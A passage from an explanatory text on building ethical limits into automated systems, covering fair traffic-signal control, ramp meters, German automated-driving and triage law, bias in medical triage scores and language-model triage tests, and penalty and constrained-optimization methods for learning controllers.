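The rules against intended harm and targeting would not protect this driver, because the delay is a side effect and any other car in the same place would wait just as long. Long waits can also become dangerous, since Riehl and colleagues note that drivers who find a wait unfair may run the red light.

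### Recent attempts to make signals fairer

Riehl and colleagues simulated five junctions in Esslingen, Germany, during a weekday afternoon peak. They tried two changes to a controller modelled on SCOOT and SCATS. One reduces the extra green time the busiest approach gets when vehicles elsewhere have waited a long time. The other switches the signal early for a vehicle that has just missed a green light, then restores the lost time in the next cycle. Both follow fixed rules, although an optimization program tuned their settings to minimize average delay.

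| Controller | Average delay (s) | Longest delay (s) | Median delay, main road (s) | Median delay, side roads (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOOT/SCATS model | 127 | 878 | 115 | 138 |
| With waiting times | 114 | 852 | 98 | 129 |
| With early switching | 129 | 808 | 115 | 140 |
| Max-Pressure | 145 | 1,247 | 133 | 164 |
| Fixed cycle | 325 | 2,677 | 318 | 338 |

Counting waiting times increased throughput by 2.8% and reduced the median delay on both kinds of road, so fairness did not require a sacrifice here. Riehl and colleagues also conclude that it reduced discrimination against side roads, but the evidence for this is weak. The gap between the median delays on main and side roads grew from 22 to 31 seconds, because the main road's delay fell more. In a separate breakdown of average delays, the gap shrank from 6 seconds to 2, but delays rose on both kinds of road, which does not fit the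 fall in the overall average.

Neither change guarantees that anyone gets to go within a set time, and the longest delay was still over 13 minutes. The waiting-time formula, as published, can stop a busy approach from gaining green time but cannot reduce the green time it already has.

Researchers have also trained controllers to reduce the longest delay or the spread of travel times. How they measure fairness affects whom they protect. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) defines "maximum starvation" as the longest period during which the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds. This measure would detect a long wait by the lone car on the side street, but it can miss one driver's long wait on a busy approach. If one driver has waited ten minutes and 20 others ten seconds, the average is only 38 seconds. The paper's other measure,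 the 99th-percentile wait, does not measure how long the slowest 1% wait.

*Fair and Safe* (2025) describes an intersection controller that gives vehicles more priority the longer they wait, but stops increasing it after ten time steps so that no vehicle gains too much. A side constraint would instead limit how long a driver could be made to wait.

### Minnesota turns off its ramp meters

In 2000, public complaints led Minnesota to switch off about 430 ramp meters in Minneapolis–St Paul, although the system worked well by most measures. Ramp meters are signals that let vehicles onto a freeway a few at a time, so that traffic already on it keeps moving. According to Streets.mn's *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014), the state's transport department commissioned three university studies to avoid a shutdown, but in May 2000 the legislature insisted on one. The shutdown test ran from 16 October to 8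 December.

Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) compared five weeks with the meters on and five weeks with them off. Without meters, the freeways carried 14% less traffic at peak times. Crashes on normally metered freeways rose from 261 to 476. Using data from earlier years, the consultants estimated that darker evenings and worse weather would have raised the total to 377 anyway, and they attributed the other 99 crashes, an increase of 26%, to the shutdown. One autumn in one city is limited evidence, but eight other evaluations found that meters reduced crashes by 32% on average.

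The meters saved little time on an ordinary day. Drivers had waited an average of 2.3 minutes at metered ramps in the peak period, and a nine-mile stretch of freeway took 2.5 minutes longer without meters. Most of the meters' estimated benefit of $40 million a year came from avoiding unexpected delays and crashes. Drivers with long trips from the outer suburbs valued the meters most, while drivers on the I-35W corridor tended to think their trips had become shorter without them.

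After experiencing the shutdown, about 70% of surveyed corridor users wanted the state to modify the ramp meter system, up from 60%. Another 10% wanted it restored unchanged, and 20% wanted the meters to stay off. The state transportation department shortened the meters' hours, made the lights change faster and left some meters flashing yellow. It later set maximum waits of four minutes at ordinary ramps and two minutes at ramps between freeways. Support for a complete shutdown fell from 21% to about 14% in 2001, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002).

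The U.S. Department of Transportation also reports that freeway speeds fell by 5 to 10% between 2000 and 2001. The compromise may have contributed to this, but so could other changes in traffic. Starting in March 2002, some meters adjusted automatically to the length of the queue on the ramp.

Minnesota's experience with ramp meters complicates the case for waiting limits. Drivers at the ramps could see how long the system made them wait, but the people it saved from crashes never knew they had been saved. If shorter waits cause more crashes, a waiting limit spares some people inconvenience by exposing others to injury. A traffic controller therefore needs a limit on danger as well as on delay.

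### Germany's rules for unavoidable accidents

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) proposed rules for self-driving vehicles that cannot avoid an accident. Software must put human life before property and animals. It must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, or offset victims against one another. People involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

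The commission also accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, which seems to conflict with the ban on offsetting. It explained that such programming can be in everyone's interest if it reduces each road user's risk equally before anyone knows who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people but lowers the risk for all.

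In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member of the commission contrasts programming automated cars for collisions with shooting down a hijacked plane, which Germany's Constitutional Court has ruled out. The authorities can identify the people on the plane, while a programmer does not know whom the software will hit.

Few programs would meet the condition of equal benefit. If cars always steered towards the smaller group, people who walk in groups would become safer, but someone who usually cycles alone could face more danger than before. The commission still rejected sacrificing one person to save several. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and the car can only reduce the number who die.

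Germany made some of these rules binding in its 2021 law on autonomous driving. An autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm, must give human life the highest priority, and must not weight lives by personal characteristics. The law does not explicitly ban offsetting victims against one another. In the bill that preceded the law, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government explained that it preferred general rules because any list of specific dilemmas would be incomplete.

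*The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) points out that the law does not define "personal characteristic", so it is unclear whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from someone who obeys the law. The paper also calls for a clear statement on whether a car may consider the number of people in danger. A 2022 decree requires that people outside the vehicle receive no less protection than its occupants.

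### A vehicle that distributes risk

Most driving decisions change the odds of an accident without forcing a choice between victims. A car that leaves more room for a cyclist may have to drive closer to oncoming traffic. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that accounts for these shifts in risk and analyses its principles in 2,000 scenarios.

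The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path creates for every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and uses speed, mass, and the angle and area of impact. It distinguishes people inside vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists, but does not account for age or gender.

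The planner first discards paths above a maximum acceptable risk if a better path exists. For example, it will stay behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous. It then scores the remaining paths for comfort, progress and risk, with the risk part given by

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

Here $J_B$ is the average risk, $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, and $J_M$ depends on the worst possible harm, however unlikely. $J_R$ gives less weight to people responsible for the danger, such as those who break traffic rules. The weights $w$ determine how much each part matters.

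Suppose one path gives the car's passenger a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a cyclist a risk of 7 in 10,000, while a second path gives each of them a risk of 5 in 10,000. The average risks are 4 and 5 in 10,000, so minimizing average risk favours the first path. If the weight on average risk, $w_B$, is 1 and the other terms are equal, the planner chooses the second path once the equality weight, $w_E$, exceeds one-sixth. But if the only alternative gave both people a risk of 7 in 10,000, the planner would choose it over the first path once $w_E$ exceeded one-half. That would endanger the passenger without helping the cyclist, so a designer should not make the equality weight too large.

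If every path exceeds the risk limit, the planner ignores comfort and progress and picks a path by its risk score alone. The car therefore always has a permitted action, but the limit protects nobody in the most dangerous situations. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the limit's value to public debate and suggest the present safety of human drivers as an initial guide. Their discount for road users who are responsible for a risk also raises the question about jaywalkers that the German law leaves open.

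*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) examines the claim that an existing planner distributes risk fairly. It proposes a planner that can switch between minimizing risk from the automated vehicle's perspective and from those of other road users. The choice matters because a path that is safe for the car may be dangerous for a cyclist.

### From one vehicle to a whole network

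A city's traffic controller might recognize vehicles by their number plates or the signals they transmit. The ban on weighting people by personal traits applies here too, so the controller should not give a councillor's private car a run of green lights or delay drivers from a district that rarely complains. It may still give priority to an ambulance on an emergency call, because this depends on the emergency and not on who is driving.

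The commission's argument for minimizing total injuries applies less well to traffic controllers, because it depends on not knowing who the victims will be. A controller that recognizes vehicles may be able to identify them. Even a controller that only counts cars will delay and endanger much the same people each morning if it neglects the same side street. Hiding number plates from the controller would prevent favouritism, but the street's residents would still need a limit on the delay or danger imposed on them.

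The protection for uninvolved people applies to routing. If a controller relieves a main road by sending lorries past a school, it moves danger onto people who did nothing to cause the congestion. Under the 2021 bill, an autonomous vehicle must check any manoeuvre that its remote human supervisor orders, and stop safely instead if the manoeuvre would endanger people. Vehicles could treat a central controller's instructions the same way.

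Geisslinger's risk limit would need to change, because it applies to one manoeuvre at a time. If 100 cars a day each exposed a cyclist to a one-in-a-million risk of serious injury, the cyclist's risk over 250 days would be about 2.5%, even if every car stayed within its limit. A network controller could cap each person's total risk, but measuring it would mean tracking them around the city. The commission considered central control of all vehicles ethically questionable unless it could safely rule out total surveillance and manipulation. The city could instead calculate the yearly risk to someone who used a given route every day, and cap that without tracking anyone.

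## Who goes without care when hospitals must ration it?

In everyday emergency department triage, as at a road junction, everyone normally gets a turn eventually. A nurse decides the order, putting a patient with chest pain ahead of one with a sprained ankle. Many American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1, for patients who need life-saving treatment immediately, to level 5, for those who need little more than an examination. The hospital intends to treat everybody, though a mistake can kill someone who waits too long.

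Crisis triage begins when a hospital has too few ventilators or intensive-care beds for the patients who need them to survive. Everyday triage treats the patient closest to death first, but many crisis plans put that patient last, because a ventilator used for someone who will probably die anyway could have saved someone else.

### Scoring patients for a ventilator

Many American crisis plans rely on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. Doctors give a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys, so the worst possible total is 24. The score's inventors designed it to describe how sick intensive-care patients were, and it was later used to choose between patients.

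*A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (White and Lo, 2020) uses SOFA scores to rank patients. A patient gets 1 point for a SOFA score below 6, 2 points for 6 to 8, 3 points for 9 to 11 and 4 points for 12 or more. Patients get 2 more points if they have another illness that substantially reduces long-term survival, or 4 more if they are likely to die of one within a year. Patients with the lowest totals have the highest priority.

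Suppose three patients need the last ventilator. Anna was healthy before she fell ill. Ben has cerebral palsy and has never been able to speak. Clara has serious heart failure, but her present illness is the mildest of the three.

| Patient | SOFA score | Points for SOFA | Points for other illness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Clara | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

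Anna gets the ventilator. Clara has the best SOFA score but loses because she is given points for a heart condition that may harm her years from now. Older people have more such illnesses, so these points tend to count against them even though the formula does not include age. White and Lo also suggest breaking ties in favor of the younger patient.

Ben's disability accounts for two of his nine SOFA points. Doctors score the brain with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. On an ordinary day Ben gets 4, 1 and 6, or 11 out of 15, which SOFA wrongly counts as moderate brain failure. Without those two points he would score 7 and tie with Anna.

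An Alabama plan from 2010 excluded patients more directly, by listing severe intellectual disability as a reason to deny a ventilator. The state withdrew the plan in 2020 after a civil-rights complaint. Utah and Tennessee later agreed with federal officials that hospitals should adjust the scores for disabilities like Ben's and should not give someone else the ventilator that a disabled patient brings from home.

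Ranking patients by their chance of survival is imprecise even as a way to save the most lives. The average number of lives saved by giving a patient a ventilator is their chance of surviving with it minus their chance without it. Suppose Clara's chances are 90% with it and 50% without, and Anna's are 70% and 10%. Clara is more likely to survive, but the ventilator saves 0.4 lives on average if she gets it and 0.6 if Anna does. SOFA doesn't estimate these differences or account for how long each patient will need the ventilator.

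### Racial differences in a score that ignores race

*Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) tested SOFA on the records of 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 American hospitals. About 24% of the patients were Black and the rest were white. SOFA predicted deaths poorly. When one patient died and another survived, the one who died had the worse score only 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A more detailed score, based on laboratory results and vital signs, reached 76%.

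Both scores overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation of a widely used crisis plan, 81.6% of Black patients fell into the lower-priority groups. The scores wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the highest-priority group.

Part of the cause is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, and SOFA treats a creatinine level that has been high for years as if the kidneys had suddenly failed. Leaving creatinine out reduced the racial error. The study is large, but it simulated the allocation, so it cannot show how many patients a hospital would have turned away or how doctors would have used the scores.

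SOFA would pass the swap test for targeting, because swapping two patients' races without changing their blood results leaves their scores the same. A hospital therefore needs a second check of whether the score is equally accurate for each group. Ben's case needs a third check, because people who cannot speak are such a small group that they may barely affect any average.

### Germany's triage law, 2021 to 2026

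Germany tried to settle these questions by statute. During the COVID-19 pandemic, only medical societies' recommendations governed crisis triage, and people with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that this left them unprotected. The court agreed on 16 December 2021 and required the legislature to ensure that nobody would be disadvantaged because of a disability when hospitals allocated intensive care in a pandemic.

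Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which the Library of Congress' *Germany* describes. Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. The section also banned what Germans call ex-post triage, which means taking a ventilator or bed from one patient to give it to another.

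The section thus restricted both the information doctors could use in a decision and the actions they could take. Under the first restriction, Clara's two points for heart failure would not have counted unless the condition also threatened her survival now. Without those points, she would probably have had priority over Anna. The law applied only where a communicable disease had at least partly caused the shortage, so section 5c would not have protected patients if a power grid failure alone had filled the wards.

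Fourteen specialists in emergency and intensive care, backed by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged the law. The court decided in their favour on 23 September 2025 and published its order on 4 November. It held that the freedom to practise an occupation includes a doctor's freedom to choose whether and how to treat. Only a valid law can restrict that freedom, and the federal parliament had no power to pass this one. Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) explains that the federal government may legislate to prevent and combat diseases, but that detailed rules for allocating care fall outside that power. Two of the eight judges dissented. The doctors also argued that the law violated their freedom of conscience, but they lost on that point because they had described their work only in general terms, without citing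 a particular treatment decision.

The official notice, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), voids all of section 5c. The court's objection concerned who may write the rule, as did the American energy regulator's objection to PJM's plan for data centres. The court did not decide whether a ban on ex-post triage is acceptable in itself.

Doctors' representatives welcomed the result with some reservations. The medical chamber in Bremen, where two of the complainants work, had opposed the ban on ex-post triage since November 2022 because it feared the ban would severely limit what doctors could do. In Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), the chamber's president, Christina Hillebrecht, praised the court's defence of medical freedom but regretted that it had not examined the rules themselves.

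Disability bodies stressed that the 2021 order still binds the state. Two days after publication, Germany's federal and state disability commissioners called on the 16 states to agree quickly on uniform rules, arguing that a person's survival must not depend on where they live (*Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025).

The German Disability Council published more detailed proposals in April 2026 in its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*. It wants to keep the ban on ex-post triage, prohibit frailty scales, require written reasons and give each hospital a trained advocate for disabled patients. It also wants to forbid doctors from comparing the survival chances of patients who all have a real chance of surviving. Doctors would then use short-term survival chances only to decide who is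 eligible, and would need another way to choose among eligible patients.

The council does not propose a way to choose between patients. Drawing lots is an obvious candidate, but it can save fewer lives. If one patient has an 80% chance of surviving with the ventilator, another has a 30% chance, and neither can live without it, always choosing the first saves 0.8 lives on average, while drawing lots saves 0.55. The council accepts such a loss because prejudice about disability gets in when patients are compared. Ben's SOFA score suggests that this worry is justified, though where the error is known, correcting the score would sacrifice fewer lives.

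The states have moved slowly, and no agreed replacement had become law by June 2026. In December 2025 the Berlin government answered a parliamentary question from a Green member, Wahlen (2025), in *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*. It wanted the same rules in every state and said that the states were discussing how to proceed, but it did not say what a joint bill would contain or when it would come. At their June 2026 meeting, the state health ministers agreed that a statute must protect disabled people and give doctors legal certainty (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026). They commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states can pass such a statute or whether it has to be a federal law, and the opinion is also to propose a text.

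Until one does, the treating doctors decide. Heuking advises that prosecutors can no longer charge doctors for departing from section 5c, but that doctors who fall below professional standards still risk prosecution, even if they followed the old survival criterion.

### Is taking a ventilator away harm as a means?

The ban on ex-post triage was a side constraint in the strict sense, because it held however many more people a hospital could have saved by moving ventilators from one patient to another. Doctors could still end treatment that had become futile or that the patient refused. It is less clear whether the ban follows from the more general ban on harm as a means.

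Suppose Frank is on a hospital's last ventilator and has a 30% chance of surviving. Greta then arrives, and she would have an 80% chance on the same ventilator. Each will die without it. If the doctors move the ventilator to Greta, Frank will die, but the expected number of survivors will rise from 0.3 to 0.8.

The doctors need Frank's ventilator but not his death. Greta would still live if he unexpectedly began to breathe on his own, and the ventilator would have been free if he had never come to the hospital. His death is therefore a side effect by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deletion test. Warren Quinn, whose version of double effect covers involving people in a plan as well as harming them, distinguished between exploiting a person and removing one who is in the way. He thought the second less objectionable. It also describes Frank better, because he is an obstacle to the doctors'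 plan, whereas the well-known household in the power shortage was useful to the controller.

On the other hand, taking the machine from Frank is hard to separate from stopping his breathing. A doctor who claims to intend only the first invites the same doubt as a bomber who claims to intend only that civilians *appear* dead until the war ends. The formal definition by Ward and colleagues also counts Frank's death as intended, because guaranteeing it would make waiting as good as disconnecting him. If he were certain to die within minutes whatever the doctors did, they could wait and then give the machine to Greta.

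That verdict probably shows a flaw in the definition. It counts any result that would have freed the machine as a reason for acting, even one the doctors would gladly avoid. A ban on intended harm would forbid reallocation if its designer used this definition but allow it if the designer used the deletion test, and the designer might not notice that choosing between them had decided the question.

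The stronger case against withdrawal depends on the baseline, as it did when a utility cut a feeder. Frank may have the ventilator only on loan, or his admission may give him a claim to it for as long as the treatment might work. The German Ethics Council took the second view in its 2020 recommendations on the pandemic. It held that ending a treatment that is still indicated in order to save someone else is not objectively lawful, though it expected courts to be lenient with a doctor who did so in good conscience.

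New York's 2015 guidelines are closer to the first view. They make ventilator treatment a trial. Doctors formally reassess each patient after 48 and 120 hours, and may withdraw the ventilator from a patient who is not improving enough. People who use ventilators at home or in long-term care keep them there, but if they enter an acute hospital, they come under the same rules as everyone else. Disabled people objected that this would make them afraid to seek treatment.

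A ban on withdrawal favours patients who arrive first, who may be those who live near the hospital or recognize their symptoms early. Doctors may also hesitate to start an uncertain treatment if they cannot later stop it for another patient's sake.

Without any ban, though, software that recalculated every hour could disconnect a patient with a 60% chance of survival whenever one with a 61% chance arrived, and do it again an hour later. Each switch would seem to raise the expected number of survivors, but interrupting treatment would probably lower the actual number, and every patient on the ward would be insecure. Fixed reassessment times prevent most of this. A cap on the risk to each person cannot decide between Frank and Greta, because whichever one is treated, the other is left to die.

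### Testing language models on triage

Researchers have given language models the same kind of choice, mostly in tests that did not affect patients' care. The largest experiment, reported in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), resembles the swap test. Omar, Soffer and colleagues took 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented, and wrote each in 32 versions with the same medical facts. One version did not describe the patient's background, and the others added details such as race, income, housing or sexuality. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

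The models' recommendations changed with the labels given to patients. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having high incomes, and often recommended only basic tests or none for those described as having low or middle incomes.

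In a crowded department, a more urgent recommendation for one patient makes another wait longer, and an unnecessary invasive procedure harms the patient who undergoes it. The models judged one patient at a time, so the experiment did not measure who would have gone without care. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, and a hospital would have to repeat the comparison on whichever model it installed.

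In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and the team presented each under 16 conditions, for 960 answers. The product recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of the emergencies. It recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis or approaching respiratory failure it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It was also more likely to change its advice in borderline cases when a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

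Race and gender made no statistically significant difference, although the sample was too small to exclude differences that would matter to patients. Similar treatment across groups also doesn't show that a model is safe, since it can still endanger all of them.

Human triage is also far from perfect. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax et al., 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. Nurses assigned too little urgency in 3.3% of all visits and too much in 28.9%. About a third of the patients who went on to need a life-stabilizing intervention had not been given either of the two most urgent levels. Black patients were 18.5% more likely than white patients, in relative terms, to be assigned too little urgency. The one-third figure is the fairer comparison with ChatGPT Health's 52%, but the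 nurses saw real patients, while the product answered written cases that doctors had designed to be difficult in places.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) comes closest to crisis triage. It asked several language models to choose which of two patients should receive a donated kidney and compared their choices with people's. The models weighted the patients' characteristics quite differently from people. They also rarely declined to choose, even when offered a coin toss, whereas people were often undecided. For patients as evenly matched as Anna and a correctly scored Ben, that decisiveness is a fault, because every hospital running the same model would apply the same small, arbitrary preference and put the same sort of patient last each time. Further training on a small number of human decisions often made the models more consistent and more likely to be undecided.

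### Which systems hospitals use, and who decides

Hospitals already use software in everyday triage. TriageGO, an American product, estimates a patient's risk from vital signs, complaints and medical history and recommends an urgency level, which the nurse can accept or change. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor et al., 2025) compared visits to three emergency departments in Connecticut before and after its introduction. Afterwards, the levels nurses assigned better matched patients' later needs, and patients moved through the departments faster, though other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. Crisis plans also leave the final decision to people, usually a triage officer or a committee that does not treat the patients.

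Human review protects patients less when software decides whose case a doctor sees. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a program that selected patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Patients above the 97th percentile of its risk score qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The score predicted medical costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients at the 97th percentile had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Selecting by illness would have raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

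The United Kingdom went further in 2018, when it introduced a score to decide which patient is offered a liver from a deceased donor. The score is the time a patient is estimated to live over the next five years with a transplant, minus the estimate without one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the five-year limit disadvantages younger patients.

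Suppose a 25-year-old would live 4.6 of the next five years with a new liver and 3.6 without it, a gain of 1 year. A 60-year-old would live 4.2 years with it and 2.2 without it, a gain of 2. Because the score counts only those five years, the liver goes to the older patient, even if the transplant would give the younger one 30 more years after that and the older one 10. Surgeons and patients can refuse a liver offered to them, but a surgeon whose patient never reaches the top of the list receives no offer.

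## How can a prohibition be written into a learning controller?

Anyone can read the formula behind the United Kingdom's liver score and work out whom it disadvantages. A learning controller's policy comes from training rather than a readable formula, so a designer has to build a prohibition into the training problem. The loosest method is to penalize the controller for breaking the rule. Stricter methods make the forbidden policies unavailable to it.

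### Putting a price on the forbidden act

In the evening shortage, a penalty on using the well-known household had to exceed 600 to change the controller's choice. On a much worse evening, cutting the two feeders might cause losses 100 times as large, 65,000 and 100,000 units, while cutting off the household still causes a loss of 50. The penalty would then have to exceed 64,950. If a designer had cautiously set it at 10,000, the controller would again cut off the household.

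A bad enough shortage can outweigh a fixed penalty for a forbidden action unless the penalty is larger than the worst loss the grid could suffer. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that a prohibition takes priority as long as every forbidden action scores below the best permitted one, so a large finite penalty can be enough.

A large penalty causes problems when the controller is unsure whether a plan breaks the rule. If the penalty is 10 million units of welfare, a plan with a 1-in-100,000 chance of breaking the rule has an expected penalty of 100, and the controller will take that risk to save 101 units. A plan with a 1-in-1,000 chance has an expected penalty of 10,000, and the controller will black out 1,000 homes to avoid it if the blackout loses less welfare than that. The penalty that rules out a plan that is sure to break the rule also determines how much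 welfare the controller will give up to avoid each small risk, and the designer may never have considered those trade-offs.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements, partly because sometimes no penalty produces the policy the designer wants. Suppose a controller has three possible policies. Policy A wrongly cuts off 10 people a year and loses nothing elsewhere, policy B cuts off 5 and loses 6 units elsewhere, and policy C cuts off nobody and loses 10 units. If the utility's limit is 5 people, B is the best of the three. With a penalty of $p$ per person, the total losses are $10p$ for A, $6 + 5p$ for B and 10 for C. B beats A only if $p$ is above 1.2 and beats C only if $p$ is below 0.8, so no penalty makes the controller choose B. Choosing randomly between A and C would do slightly better than B on average,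 but a utility could hardly defend that to the people cut off.

Penalties are also hard to tune. Ramirez and colleagues replicate an experiment that aimed to produce a neural network with at least half its parameters set to zero, and finding a suitable penalty took seven training runs. They add that when a penalty enforces a rule, it is hard to spot that the rule has been weakened. If a utility lowers its penalty from 10,000 to 500, the change can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit from zero people to ten is plainly a change of policy. They accept that penalties suit mere preferences, and that a system that respects a limit on the data it was trained on can still break it on new data.

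### Limits on expected violations

A constrained Markov decision process keeps violations out of the reward and counts them separately. The cost $c(s,a)$ might be 1 whenever the controller wrongly cuts someone off, and 0 otherwise. The controller looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

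The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which amounts to a penalty that adjusts itself. The program maximizes

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$, which is never negative, is the current price of a violation. After each round of training the program updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

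The price rises while the controller exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare. The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast.

Suppose every evening is like the original shortage, so that cutting the household off always saves 600 units. Let the limit be 0.01 violations per evening and the step size 100. At first $\lambda$ is 0 and the controller cuts the household off every evening, so $\lambda$ rises by 100 × (1 − 0.01) = 99 each round. After seven rounds $\lambda$ reaches 693 and the controller stops cutting the household off. Violations are now below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 1 each round until it reaches 599. The controller then cuts the household off again and $\lambda$ rises to 698. From then on, the controller breaks the rule in one round out of every 100.

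On average this meets the limit exactly, but in any given round the policy either uses the household every evening or never uses it. An engineer who stopped training at the wrong moment would install the policy that uses it every evening. Real training runs swing back and forth in a similar way, which *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the delay between a change in the policy and the multiplier's response.

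Constrained policy optimization, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, was an early alternative for neural networks. It changes the policy in small steps, each chosen to raise the reward while keeping the estimated cost under the limit. This makes training steadier, but the limit still applies only to the expected total cost.

In *AdaFair-MARL*, Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025) compared fixed penalties with an adjustable multiplier in a simulated hospital. Three software agents resuscitate a patient and are meant to share the work. Jain's index measures how evenly they share it, from one-third when a single agent does everything to 1 when all three do the same amount.

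| Method | Final $\lambda$ | Task success | Workload index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 83% | 0.33 |
| Fixed penalty | 10 | 87% | 0.43 |
| Fixed penalty | 30 | 90% | 0.47 |
| Index of at least 0.55 | 3.6 | 93% | 0.60 |
| Index of at least 0.65 | 5.6 | 90% | 0.64 |
| Index of at least 0.75 | 7.4 | 90% | 0.67 |
| Index of at least 0.85 | 20 | 86% | 0.93 |

The adjustable versions shared the work more evenly and lost little or no task success. But the average index fell short of the required minimum in two of the four settings, even though Ekpo and colleagues report a constraint satisfaction of at least 0.99 in all of them. They considered enforcing the minimum at every step intractable and used a discounted average instead, which may explain part of the gap. In the strictest setting, the multiplier had also reached its preset cap of 20. A program with a fixed penalty of 30 split the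 work only half as evenly, so the two kinds of program must have differed in more than the size of the penalty.

### A hundred permitted violations

A limit of 0.01 expected violations per episode permits an average of 100 violations in 10,000 episodes. If each violation saves 600 units, an optimizer will use them, because a policy that never breaks the rule would miss 60,000 units of savings.

The controller will also use its allowed violations where they save the most. If a violation would save 600 units on 9,900 of the evenings and 64,950 on the other 100, the controller will use its whole allowance on those 100. The resulting policy resembles threshold deontology, except that nobody has chosen the threshold. Training puts it somewhere between 600 and 64,950 units, and it would move if the winters became harsher.

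An expected value also hides how violations cluster. A limit of 0.01 deaths per evening permits a single evening in 10,000 on which 100 people die. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, limit the probability of a bad outcome instead:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d\Big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Lu and Yi tested their method on a simulated grid with 14 connection points and one battery, where the cost measured how badly power lines were overloaded. The controller was allowed to exceed the overload limit with a probability of at most 15%. An ordinary constrained process can guarantee this too, but only with an expected-cost limit so tight that its best policy earned about 0.2% less. The expected-cost version also needed far more data. Lu and Yi's method found an acceptable policy in 59 of 60 trials with 1,500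 samples for each combination of state and action, while the expected-cost version found none with 10,000.

A 15% chance may be tolerable for an overloaded line, but it is 1,500 times a risk cap of one in 10,000. The formula also doesn't measure how far the cost exceeds the limit, so a utility worried about mass casualties in a single evening would need a second constraint with a higher $d$ and a much smaller $\delta$.

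### One limit for each person

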